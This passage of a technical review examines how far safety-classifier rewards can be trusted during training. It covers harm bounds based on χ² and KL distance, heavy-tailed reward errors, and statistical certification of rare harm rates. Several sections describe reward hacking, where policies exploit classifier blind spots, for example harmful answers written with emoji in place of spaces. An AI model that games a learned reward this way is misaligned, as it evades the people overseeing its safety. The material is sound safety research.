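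Bounded gap drift has the opposite weakness, because it only restates the desired conclusion with its terms rearranged. A developer with enough human labels to measure the drift could use them to estimate the change in harm directly. Before training, when there is no evidence about the trained policy, assuming that the drift will be bounded is no better supported than assuming that training will work.

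It is still useful because it lets an evaluator measure C with plentiful classifier scores and reserve the scarce human labels for measuring the gap, as in prediction-powered inference.

The results for the ideal policy suggest a more promising option between the two. Correct ranking and per-prompt calibration are both too weak to protect against every policy, but either is enough if training only reweights responses by their scores. So a developer can assume less about the classifier by assuming more about how training changes the policy. Real training doesn't follow the ideal reweighting, but the developer can measure how far it has moved the policy. Combining a limit on that movement with a property checked on the base policy, such as the average error or the correlation between score and harm, lets the developer derive a bound on the drift instead of assuming one.

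## How far can the model move before average accuracy stops protecting it?

A classifier that is accurate on the base policy's responses protects a trained policy only while the two policies produce similar responses. How far the trained policy can safely move depends on how much more likely training makes the responses that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose annotators find that 0.1% of the base policy's responses are harmful but pass the classifier. If training makes no response more than 20 times as likely, that share can rise to at most 2%. If training makes some responses 1,000 times as likely, the share could reach 100%, and the check on the base policy gives no protection.

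The largest ratio is a crude measure of distance, because one response that almost never appears can determine it. The chi-squared divergence uses an average instead:

χ² = average of [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − 1 over the trained policy's responses.

The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of how many times as likely each response has become, minus one. It is zero when the policies are identical. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 999 in this average each time it appears, but as only log 1,000, or about 6.9, in the KL divergence.

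### A guarantee from the correlation between score and harm

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward that depends on this distance. The proof assumes only that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation, here written ρ, over the base policy's responses. This assumption is much weaker than unhackability, since the score may be completely wrong about responses that the base policy rarely gives. The paper counts a policy as reward hacking if optimizing the score leaves it with a lower true reward than the base policy.

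For a safety classifier, let σ_h and σ_c be the standard deviations of harm and of the harm score over the base policy's responses. Then any policy that gives only responses the base policy could also give satisfies

(H₀ − H₁)/σ_h ≥ (1/ρ) · [(C₀ − C₁)/σ_c − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The left side is the fall in harm, in standard deviations. The bracket contains the fall in the score, also in standard deviations, minus a penalty for how far the policy has moved. The penalty is zero if the correlation is perfect or the policy hasn't moved.

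The proof takes a few lines. Rescale the reward 1 − c and the true safety 1 − h so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the base policy, and call the results Z̃ and Z. Let e = Z̃ − ρZ, the part of the reward that true safety doesn't explain. On the base policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Its average under the trained policy is therefore the base policy's average of

(π/π₀ − 1) · e.

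By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(χ² · Var(e)), which is the penalty in the theorem. The average of e under the trained policy equals the score improvement minus ρ times the true improvement, so rearranging gives the bound.

A worse classifier gives a weaker guarantee, even though a lower ρ makes the factor 1/ρ larger, because the weaker correlation also increases the penalty, and that increase outweighs the gain from 1/ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues show that at a given χ² the guaranteed improvement is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ. The second factor is about 0.72 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.27 at ρ = 0.5.

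When harm is yes-or-no, the theorem has a simpler equivalent form. Let a be the average harm score of harmful base responses minus that of harmless ones. Let s be the standard deviation of scores around the average of their own group, harmful or harmless. Then

H₁ ≤ H₀ + [(C₁ − C₀) + s · √χ²] / a.

Harm must fall if the score falls by more than s · √χ². A developer can estimate a and s by labelling a random sample of the base policy's responses.

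### How tight is the bound?

In the three-response example, harmful responses have an average score of 0.887 and refusals score 0.03, so a is 0.857. The spread s is 0.130. The missed answers make up only 2% of responses but contribute 93% of the corresponding variance. The correlation ρ is 0.95. The table compares the bound with the harm rates calculated earlier for the ideal policy.

| β | χ² | Guaranteed fall in harm (standard deviations) | Actual fall (standard deviations) | Upper bound on harm | Actual harm |
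|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.01 | 6.2 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 0.005 | 41 | −1.40 | −1.35 | 94.2% | 92.0% |

At β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that harm falls from 30% to below 10%. At β = 0.01, it allows harm to rise slightly, and harm rises by almost exactly that much. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in the proof is exact when a policy shifts probability in proportion to the classifier's errors. Strong optimization nearly does this here, eliminating overtly harmful answers and making the harmful answers that the classifier misses 18 times as likely.

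The score can't fall below zero, so the theorem can't guarantee any improvement once the model moves beyond a certain distance, which is χ² = 4.9 in this example.

The theorem is also a reason to consider replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on √χ², with weight σ_c · √(1 − ρ²), which equals s. In the example, this weight is 0.13 and the best policy has a harm rate of 3.1%, slightly lower than the 3.4% from a KL penalty with the best choice of β. The developer would still need labels to set the weight, because ρ depends on true harm.

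### High accuracy can give very little protection

A classifier can be highly accurate but only modestly correlated with harm if harm is rare. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses are harmful, and a yes/no classifier catches half of them with no false alarms. It is 99.5% accurate, but its correlation with harm is only 0.71.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a score's mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true value, its correlation with the true value is at least 1 − ε. When harm is rare, that variance is small. Here it is 0.0099, so a mean squared error of 0.005 guarantees only that the correlation is at least 0.49. The error should therefore be judged relative to the variance of harm, which an accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

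For this classifier, a is 0.5 and s is 0.05. Even if training removes every flagged response, so that C falls from 0.5% to zero, the theorem guarantees less harm only while χ² is below 0.01. A policy that just drops the flagged responses and scales up the rest has a χ² of 0.005. The theorem limits its harm to 0.71%, and its actual harm is 0.50%. The classifier in the three-response example was only 98% accurate, but its guarantee held for a much larger χ² because the base policy had so much detectable harm to remove.

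Real training runs move models much farther than this. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it is at most the logarithm of the average ratio, log(1 + χ²). In the runs by Lee and colleagues, KL reached 27 to 40 over a 100-token response. A KL of 27 implies a χ² of at least 500 billion. If the score improved by one standard deviation, the theorem would guarantee a benefit only if ρ differed from 1 by less than about one trillionth. The theorem therefore can't explain why passed harm usually fell in those runs.

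Best-of-N selection moves the policy much less. When no two responses have the same score, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2 for large N. For N = 16 it is 7.3. With a correlation of 0.95, the theorem then guarantees a benefit only if selection improves the score by more than 0.84 standard deviations.

A negative bound doesn't mean harm has risen. For every correlation ρ strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one case where some policy improves both score and truth but no policy gets a positive guarantee, and another where maximizing the bound produces a truly optimal policy. So the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the theorem will be useful.

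### Five tests of staying close

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the χ² penalty in five environments with a known reward hack:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The hack is to stop a car on the on-ramp forever, so that highway traffic flows freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some restrictions.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
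- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered.
- In the language-model test, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters. A reward model with eight billion parameters stands in for the truth.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

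| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy ended up far worse than its base policy without a penalty and better than its base policy with the χ² penalty. For the language model, χ² beat KL by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. But the χ² runs were more consistent. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the χ² policies won 52% to 54% of the time, while one of the five KL policies won only 12%.

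The larger gains in the other environments depend on what the penalty measures. A KL penalty on actions compares the two policies' choices in each situation, but over many steps, small differences in choices can lead to very different situations. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that measure, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The penalty in the last column instead measures differences in how often the policies reach each combination of state and action. The two kinds of penalty coincide for a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, but they generally differ for an AI agent that takes many steps in an environment with some randomness.

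These results support staying close to the base policy more strongly than they support the guarantee, because true reward can rise even when the theorem's bound is negative. The table also shows each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't observe. In the language-model test, the "true" reward was itself a learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack it with enough optimization.

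### What distance guarantees without any classifier

Some limits on harm need no information about the classifier. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that

|H₁ − H₀| ≤ √(KL/2).

The probability of any event, including a harmful response, can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between them. This limits decreases as well as increases, so a small KL divergence also rules out a large drop in the probability of a harmful response.

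In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.33, and Pinsker's inequality limits harm to about 71%. Checking the classifier on the base policy lets the developer use the bound based on the correlation, which limits harm to 9.4%. Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing once the KL divergence reaches 2, which is only 0.02 per token for a 100-token response.

The inequality is also loose when harm is rare. A sharper version treats each response as simply harmful or harmless, a simplification that can't increase the divergence:

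H₁ · log(H₁/H₀) + (1 − H₁) · log((1 − H₁)/(1 − H₀)) ≤ KL.

If the base harm rate is 1% and the KL divergence is 0.05, Pinsker's inequality allows a harm rate of up to 17%. The sharper version lowers that limit to 5.5%, which is still more than five times the base rate.

Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to harm itself gives a similar limit in terms of χ²:

|H₁ − H₀| ≤ √(χ² · H₀ · (1 − H₀)).

### Staying close to a filtered policy

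Wachi and colleagues use the same limit to study safety hacking. Suppose a filter removes every base response that the classifier flags, and let κ be the harmful share of the responses that pass. If a selection method then favors some passing responses over others, the probability p that it returns a harmful one satisfies

|p − κ| ≤ √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ)),

where χ² is the distance from the filtered base policy. The bound doesn't depend on the number of samples, as long as χ² stays fixed.

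In the toy simulation, 40% of samples pass the filter and 1% of all samples are harmful ones that pass, so κ, the harmful share of passing samples, is 2.5%. The upper bound on the harmful share is 7.4% at χ² = 0.1 and 18% at χ² = 1. At χ² = 0 the harmful share is still 2.5%, because limiting distance limits only how much selection amplifies the harm that passes the filter.

Average accuracy on the base policy does limit κ. If the filter passes responses with a safety score of at least b, every harmful response that passes has a scoring error of at least b. Hence

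κ ≤ (mean squared error) / (b² · q),

where q is the share of base responses that pass. With a mean squared error of 0.001, b = 0.95 and q = 0.4, at most 0.28% of passing responses are harmful.

Wachi and colleagues also propose a selection method that keeps χ² bounded. It caps the rewards, drops passing responses whose reward is below a cutoff, and samples the rest with probability proportional to how far their reward exceeds the cutoff. This limits χ² to at most the range of the capped rewards divided by a penalty weight. In the language-model experiment with the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, the method returned unsafe responses in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% when the system picked the response with the highest reward. Skywork ranked safe responses highly enough that stronger selection helped, so limiting χ², which protects against a bad ranking, gave up some of that benefit.

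### Why a KL penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails

The classifier scores considered so far lie between 0 and 1. Many reward models have no upper limit, and a KL penalty can then fail if their errors are heavy-tailed, as mentioned earlier. The proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* picks a high reward level t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward then rises by at least about c. The KL cost is at most about

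(c/t) · log(1 / P(reward > t)),

where P is the probability under the base policy. For a heavy-tailed reward the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains at least about 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.15. If it instead exceeds a million in one response out of 100,000, the gain is about the same, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the extreme rewards are errors, nearly all of either policy's responses are as good or bad as before. A χ² penalty would be large for both policies, because their χ² divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million.

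Real reward models didn't appear to have this problem in the paper's tests. Starling, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. An automated search for text with extreme rewards also found little to exploit. If 1% of responses had used the best text it found, the average reward would have risen by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might still find text that is easier to exploit.

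A score between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 from the base model can change the average score by at most about 0.012. Because two scores differ by at most 1, the ideal policy can't make any response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the base model. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a harmful answer with a base probability of one in a billion would still make up at most about 0.002% of responses. At β = 0.001 the factor is e^1000, which is too large to give any useful protection.

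A cap also has a drawback if the true stakes are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped. Similarly, if a harm score is capped at 1, a serious offence and a catastrophe may get the same score.

The paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But a safety classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent of harm. In the three-response example, the only large error is on a kind of harmful answer.

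### Low training error and high regret

The bounds above apply to a policy whose distance from the base policy is known. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what low average error guarantees when the policy can move any distance to maximize the learned reward. Lukas, one of its authors, summarizes the results on the forum LessWrong. The paper calls a data distribution safe if, for every reward model with average error of at most ε on it, the policy that maximizes the model's reward has low regret. Regret is the difference between the best achievable true reward and the policy's true reward, as a fraction of the range from worst to best.

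If the data give every possible response some probability, a small enough training error ε guarantees low regret. But the required ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest prompt-response pair in the data. Language models can write so many responses that this probability is tiny, and no realistic training error is small enough.

For a fixed ε, the problem is rare styles of harmful answer. Lukas's example is harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. If such answers make up less than ε of the data, a reward model can give them the highest reward and still have an average error below ε. The optimal policy then writes only those answers. Collecting different data may not help, because with enough distinct harmful styles, every data distribution is unsafe. If ε is 1% and there are more than 100 such styles, at least one of them must make up less than 1% of any dataset.

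A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. The paper proves a similar result for RLHF if, for every prompt, the base policy gives some bad response a low enough probability. This is partly because the faulty reward model can give rare responses very large rewards. Capping the score at 1 prevents that, but as the previous calculation showed, the cap helps only if β isn't too small.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and leaves open how much of the failure seen in practice has this cause. A classifier that has learned to recognize harmful instructions in many languages and formats might well recognize them even with emoji between the words.

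### Safety drift in other kinds of fine-tuning

Two papers from 2025 use similar bounds for training in which the developer wants to improve some other skill without making the model less safe.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. They bound the change in safety by the size of the covariance between safety and the weight exp(g/β), divided by the average weight. Here g is the probability of success, and the covariance and the average are taken over the base policy. For the ideal policy, the bound is an equality. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If they aren't, the change is at most √χ², which is looser than the limit √(χ² · H₀ · (1 − H₀)) given earlier.

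The analysis assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, and that the general path a response takes determines its chances of being correct and of being safe. It is plausible to treat correctness and safety as independent for arithmetic, but a safety classifier's reward can't be independent of safety, because it is useful only if the two are related.

Cho and colleagues compared several models before and after training, using an automated classifier to judge harm. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points in models trained with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points in two models trained by imitating written solutions. Individual models in the first group differed widely, and their safety drifted in both directions. On 1,000 harmful prompts, one seven-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 63% harmful answers to 38%, while a 32-billion-parameter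 model worsened from 10% to 16%.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) considers companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. A guard model scores each training response as it unfolds. Where the text so far looks safe, the model learns to imitate it, and where it looks unsafe, a KL penalty pulls the model back toward the original. The paper gives the bound

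H₁ ≤ H₀ + √(2 · KL) + δ,

where δ is the guard model's worst-case miss rate. But Pinsker's inequality already gives H₁ ≤ H₀ + √(KL/2), which is smaller and involves no guard model. The theorem therefore doesn't explain what the guard model contributes.

The experiments give better evidence that the new method helps. After ordinary fine-tuning on entirely harmful data, a one-billion-parameter Llama model responded safely to only 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, as judged by GPT-4o. Filtering out the training examples that the guard model flagged raised this to 79%, and the new method raised it to 89%. With another guard model that missed 18% of the harmful examples instead of 3%, the safe response rate fell by 23 points with filtering but only 4 with the new method.

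## What can a finite sample prove about one fixed model?

A finite sample can prove that a model's true average score lies below some limit, with a small, chosen risk that the limit is wrong. Concentration inequalities are the theorems that give such limits. They are simplest to apply when the developer fixes the model before anyone draws the test data, because the data then can't affect which model is tested. Testing many versions during training and keeping the best one breaks that condition.

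### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known concentration inequality in 1963. Suppose n scores are independent, come from the same distribution and lie between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the inequality in a one-sided form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≤ sample average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

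where ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof bounds the probability that U, the amount by which the sum of the scores falls short of its expected value, is at least t. For any s > 0, U reaches t exactly when e^(sU) reaches e^(st). Because e^(sU) is positive, the probability of this is at most the average of e^(sU) divided by e^(st). The scores are independent, so the average of e^(sU) is a product of n averages, one for each score. Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most e^(s²/8) when scores lie between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − st). This bound is smallest when s = 4t/n, where it equals exp(−2t²/n). Setting it equal to δ, solving for t and dividing by n gives the margin in the formula.

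With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. If annotators find 50 harmful responses in 1,000, the true harm rate is at most 8.9% with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many responses. Raising the confidence to 99.9% (δ = 0.001) with the same 1,000 responses widens the margin only to 0.059.

The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular model. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, the limit would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the tests.

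### Why rare harm needs an exact count

Hoeffding's margin depends only on n and δ, so it is 3.9 points even if none of the 1,000 responses is harmful. The inequality has to hold for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1, including the most spread-out one, where half the scores are 0 and half are 1. Harm labels with a harm rate of p have a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the responses are harmful but about 0.001 when one in a thousand is.

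For yes/no labels the number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution, so an exact limit is available. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the harm rate at which the chance of seeing so few harmful responses, or fewer, would be exactly δ. When the sample contains none, that chance is (1 − p)^n, and the limit is

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 1,000 clean responses at 95% confidence, this limit is 0.30%, about a thirteenth of Hoeffding's. At that confidence level, the limit for n clean responses is approximately 3/n, because ln 20 is close to 3.

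Certifying a harm rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean responses by the exact method and about 1.5 million by Hoeffding's inequality. For a target rate p, the exact requirement grows in proportion to 1/p and Hoeffding's in proportion to 1/p², so the difference widens as the target gets stricter.

A test that allows no harmful responses is also hard to pass. A model with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, produces 3,000 clean responses in a row only about 22% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a model needs a true rate of about 0.023%. A developer can instead allow one harmful response, which raises the required sample to about 4,700, but has to choose that rule before seeing the results.

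### Using the variance in the sample

The exact binomial method works only for yes/no outcomes. A classifier's graded score needs a bound that accepts any value between 0 and 1 and still benefits from low variance. Bennett's inequality does this, but its margin contains the true variance, which nobody observes. Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance V and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

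true average ≤ sample average + √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

This is an empirical Bernstein bound. The last term accounts for the possibility that the sample variance is too low because the sample missed some rare high scores. This term shrinks like 1/n, while the square-root term shrinks like √(V/n). When V is zero, only the last term remains, and for n = 1,000 it equals 0.0086.

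The table compares the three upper limits for 1,000 responses with yes/no labels, at 95% confidence.

| Harmful responses in 1,000 | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.86% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| 500 | 52.6% | 55.2% | 53.9% |

The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than one of the other two bounds and looser than the other when harm is rare, and slightly looser than Hoeffding when half the responses are harmful. To certify a harm rate of at most 0.1%, it needs about 8,600 responses, none of them harmful.

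The empirical Bernstein bound's gain over Hoeffding's is larger for graded scores in large samples. If 100,000 responses have an average harm score of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.0005, compared with 0.0039 for Hoeffding.

### How a t interval can certify zero harm

Many evaluations use a simpler limit, the sample average plus a multiple of s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.65 for a one-sided 95% limit in large samples. Chittepu and colleagues use this limit in their final safety test. The t limit is exact only if the scores are normally distributed. When they aren't, people rely on the central limit theorem, which makes the sample average approximately normal in large samples.

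The approximation fails when harm is rare. If no response in the sample is harmful, the average and s are both zero, so the upper limit is zero too. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 responses with no harmful ones about 37% of the time, and each time the supposed 95% limit is zero, which is below the true rate.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known success rates. The simulations drew each rate uniformly from between 0 and 1, a much easier setting than rare harm. Even so, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller samples did so less often.

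They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. That advice suits someone who wants an accurate error bar, but a safety certificate has to keep its stated error rate in the worst case, and the Wilson interval can slightly exceed it. After 1,000 clean responses, the Wilson one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.27%. If the true rate is 0.28%, a clean sample occurs 6% of the time, so the limit is too low in 6% of samples instead of at most 5%.

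For graded scores without rare extreme values, the t limit is usually a good approximation in samples of several thousand. Chittepu and colleagues also show how to use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires scores with a known minimum and maximum.

### The limit applies to whatever was averaged

These theorems bound the true average of whatever numbers are sampled, whether or not those numbers measure harm. The result is a bound on H if the numbers are human harm labels and a bound on C if they are classifier scores.

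In the earlier example, the harm rate is 1% and the classifier catches half the harm with no false alarms. It would flag about 500 responses in a sample of 100,000, and the exact method would certify that C is below 0.54%. The certificate is correct, but the harm rate is nearly twice that bound.

The safety test of Chittepu and colleagues averages the scores of a learned cost model, so its guarantee applies to C. They checked the guarantee by running their algorithm 30 times with δ = 0.1, and none of the resulting models exceeded the cost limit on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the failure probability below 9.5% with 95% confidence by the exact method, just enough to support the promised 10%. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. The check also used the cost model to identify failures, so it could not reveal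 harm that the cost model misses.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also separates the true rate from the judged one, and warns that treating an automated judge's labels as the truth can invalidate a statistical guarantee. It uses human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, so that the guarantee accounts for both sampling error and the judge's mistakes.

A larger sample can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the right value. Automated judgments vary with the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions, and collecting more responses doesn't average that variation away. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. On data from Chatbot Arena,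 a site where people compare chatbots' answers, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the sample grew, because they shrank around one judge's average while the difference between judges stayed the same.

Human labels avoid this substitution but are expensive. An audit of 200 responses, the size of Lee and colleagues' audit, can at best show that H is below 1.5%, and only if the auditors choose the responses at random and find none harmful.

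### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A developer often wants to know whether training reduced harm, which is a question about two models. The usual design gives both models the same prompts. For each prompt, subtract the base model's score from the trained model's to get a difference between −1 and 1. The general form of Hoeffding's inequality, as in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, allows each variable its own range. A range of 2 instead of 1 doubles the margin to

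√(2 · ln(1/δ)/n),

or 0.077 for 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05. An average difference of −0.05 would therefore not prove any improvement.

Pairing by prompt widens the margin in this bound, which uses only the range. If each model answered its own separate sample of 1,000 random prompts, all 2,000 scores would be independent, and the same inequality would give a smaller margin of √(ln(1/δ)/n), or 0.055. With shared prompts, the bound must also cover the possibility that the two models' scores move in opposite directions.

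In practice they usually move together, because some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer from either model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the paired difference as

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the two models' scores on the same prompt. If the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of prompts.

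Suppose the base model answers 100 of 1,000 prompts harmfully, and the trained model answers 50 of those same 100 harmfully and no others. The variance of the difference is about 0.048, compared with 0.138 for independent samples. An empirical Bernstein bound, with its last term doubled for the wider range, has a margin of 0.036. This proves that harm fell by at least 1.4 percentage points. Neither Hoeffding margin is small enough to prove this.

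With yes/no labels, an exact test can also use only the prompts on which the models' labels differ. If training had not reduced harm, each of these labels would be no more likely to improve than to worsen, so the chance of five improvements in five such prompts would be at most 1 in 32. Five changed labels can therefore be enough to show at 95% confidence that harm fell, if all five improve, though not by how much.

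Pairing helps only to the extent that harm depends on the prompt. If each response is harmful by chance, at the same rate for every prompt, the covariance is zero. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces this chance variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows the combined effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points, but pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

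### What can break the guarantee

All the bounds above assume independent samples. Training logs contain several responses to each prompt, which are not independent draws from the prompt distribution. Suppose a log has 125 prompts with eight responses each, and none of the 1,000 responses is harmful. If the eight responses to any prompt are always all harmful or all harmless, the sample contains only 125 independent cases, and the exact upper limit is 2.4% rather than 0.3%.

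Miller measured the same effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error that allowed for shared passages was three times the ordinary one, so the questions carried about as much information as a thousand independent ones. For K responses to each of n prompts, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

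Raising K shrinks only the second part. If 1% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, extra responses to the same prompts add no information.

A safe remedy is to average each prompt's responses and treat the n averages as the sample. The averages lie between 0 and 1, so the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds still apply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to paraphrases by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. Corrected standard errors are less reliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal-theory intervals did not achieve their stated coverage in small samples, even after a correction for grouping.

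The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will later receive. Suppose a model answers 2% of dangerous requests harmfully and never causes harm otherwise. If 1% of test prompts are dangerous requests, H is 0.02%. If 20% of real users' prompts are dangerous requests, H is 0.4%, even though the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after deployment and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

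*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) defines the probability of a bad behaviour only relative to a stated prompt distribution. The paper estimates how often 12 models produce extremely long or repetitive output under artificial prompt distributions, and the results vary substantially between distributions. It presents the figures as controlled comparisons, not forecasts of behaviour in use.

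Finally, the scores need known limits. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range, so scores between −10 and 10 have a margin 20 times as wide as scores between 0 and 1. Without any limit, there is no valid margin. For example, if one response in a million scores a million and the rest score zero, the true average is 1, but a sample of 10,000 responses contains only zeros 99% of the time. Cost models trained on preference pairs usually have no built-in limit, so someone has to clip or rescale their scores before applying these bounds.

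### Harm too rare to sample

At a million queries a day, a harm rate of 0.1% means a thousand harmful responses daily. Certifying a harm rate of at most one in a million would take about three million responses, all reliably labeled as harmless.

Such rare harm does occur in models that look safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always chose its most probable next token, an automated judge found harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to every request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. One harmless answer to a request is therefore weak evidence that the model will always answer that request harmlessly. Neither percentage estimates H, which averages over all the answers.

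Angell and colleagues measure such small probabilities by altering the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method, called importance sampling, gives estimates that are correct on average. It matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

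But an estimate is not a guaranteed limit. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model does produce, most samples will not contain it and the estimate will usually be too low. The weights can also be so large that Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful margin.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance. They object to Clopper–Pearson intervals for two reasons. When harm is rare, the lower limit stays at zero until the sample contains a harmful response, so until then the interval can't rule out a perfectly safe model. Both limits also hold only at a chosen confidence level.

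Their alternative treats all possible responses to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model supplies the probability of every branch, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability that a response opens with those tokens. They define harm so that every continuation of a harmful opening is also harmful. The sum of the probabilities of separate harmful openings therefore can't exceed the true probability of harm. For example, if a search finds two such openings with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the model gives a harmful response to that prompt at least 0.04% of the time.

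The search does not have to find every harmful opening, because missing some only makes the lower bound smaller. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then explore the openings that are both probable and similar to the harmful examples.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting, plain sampling usually found no harmful response, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search usually found some, and its lower bounds in those settings ranged from about 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 10⁻⁶. Such a small budget exaggerates the tree search's advantage. The upper bounds reported for samples with no harmful responses imply that those samples contained only about 11 to 95 responses each.

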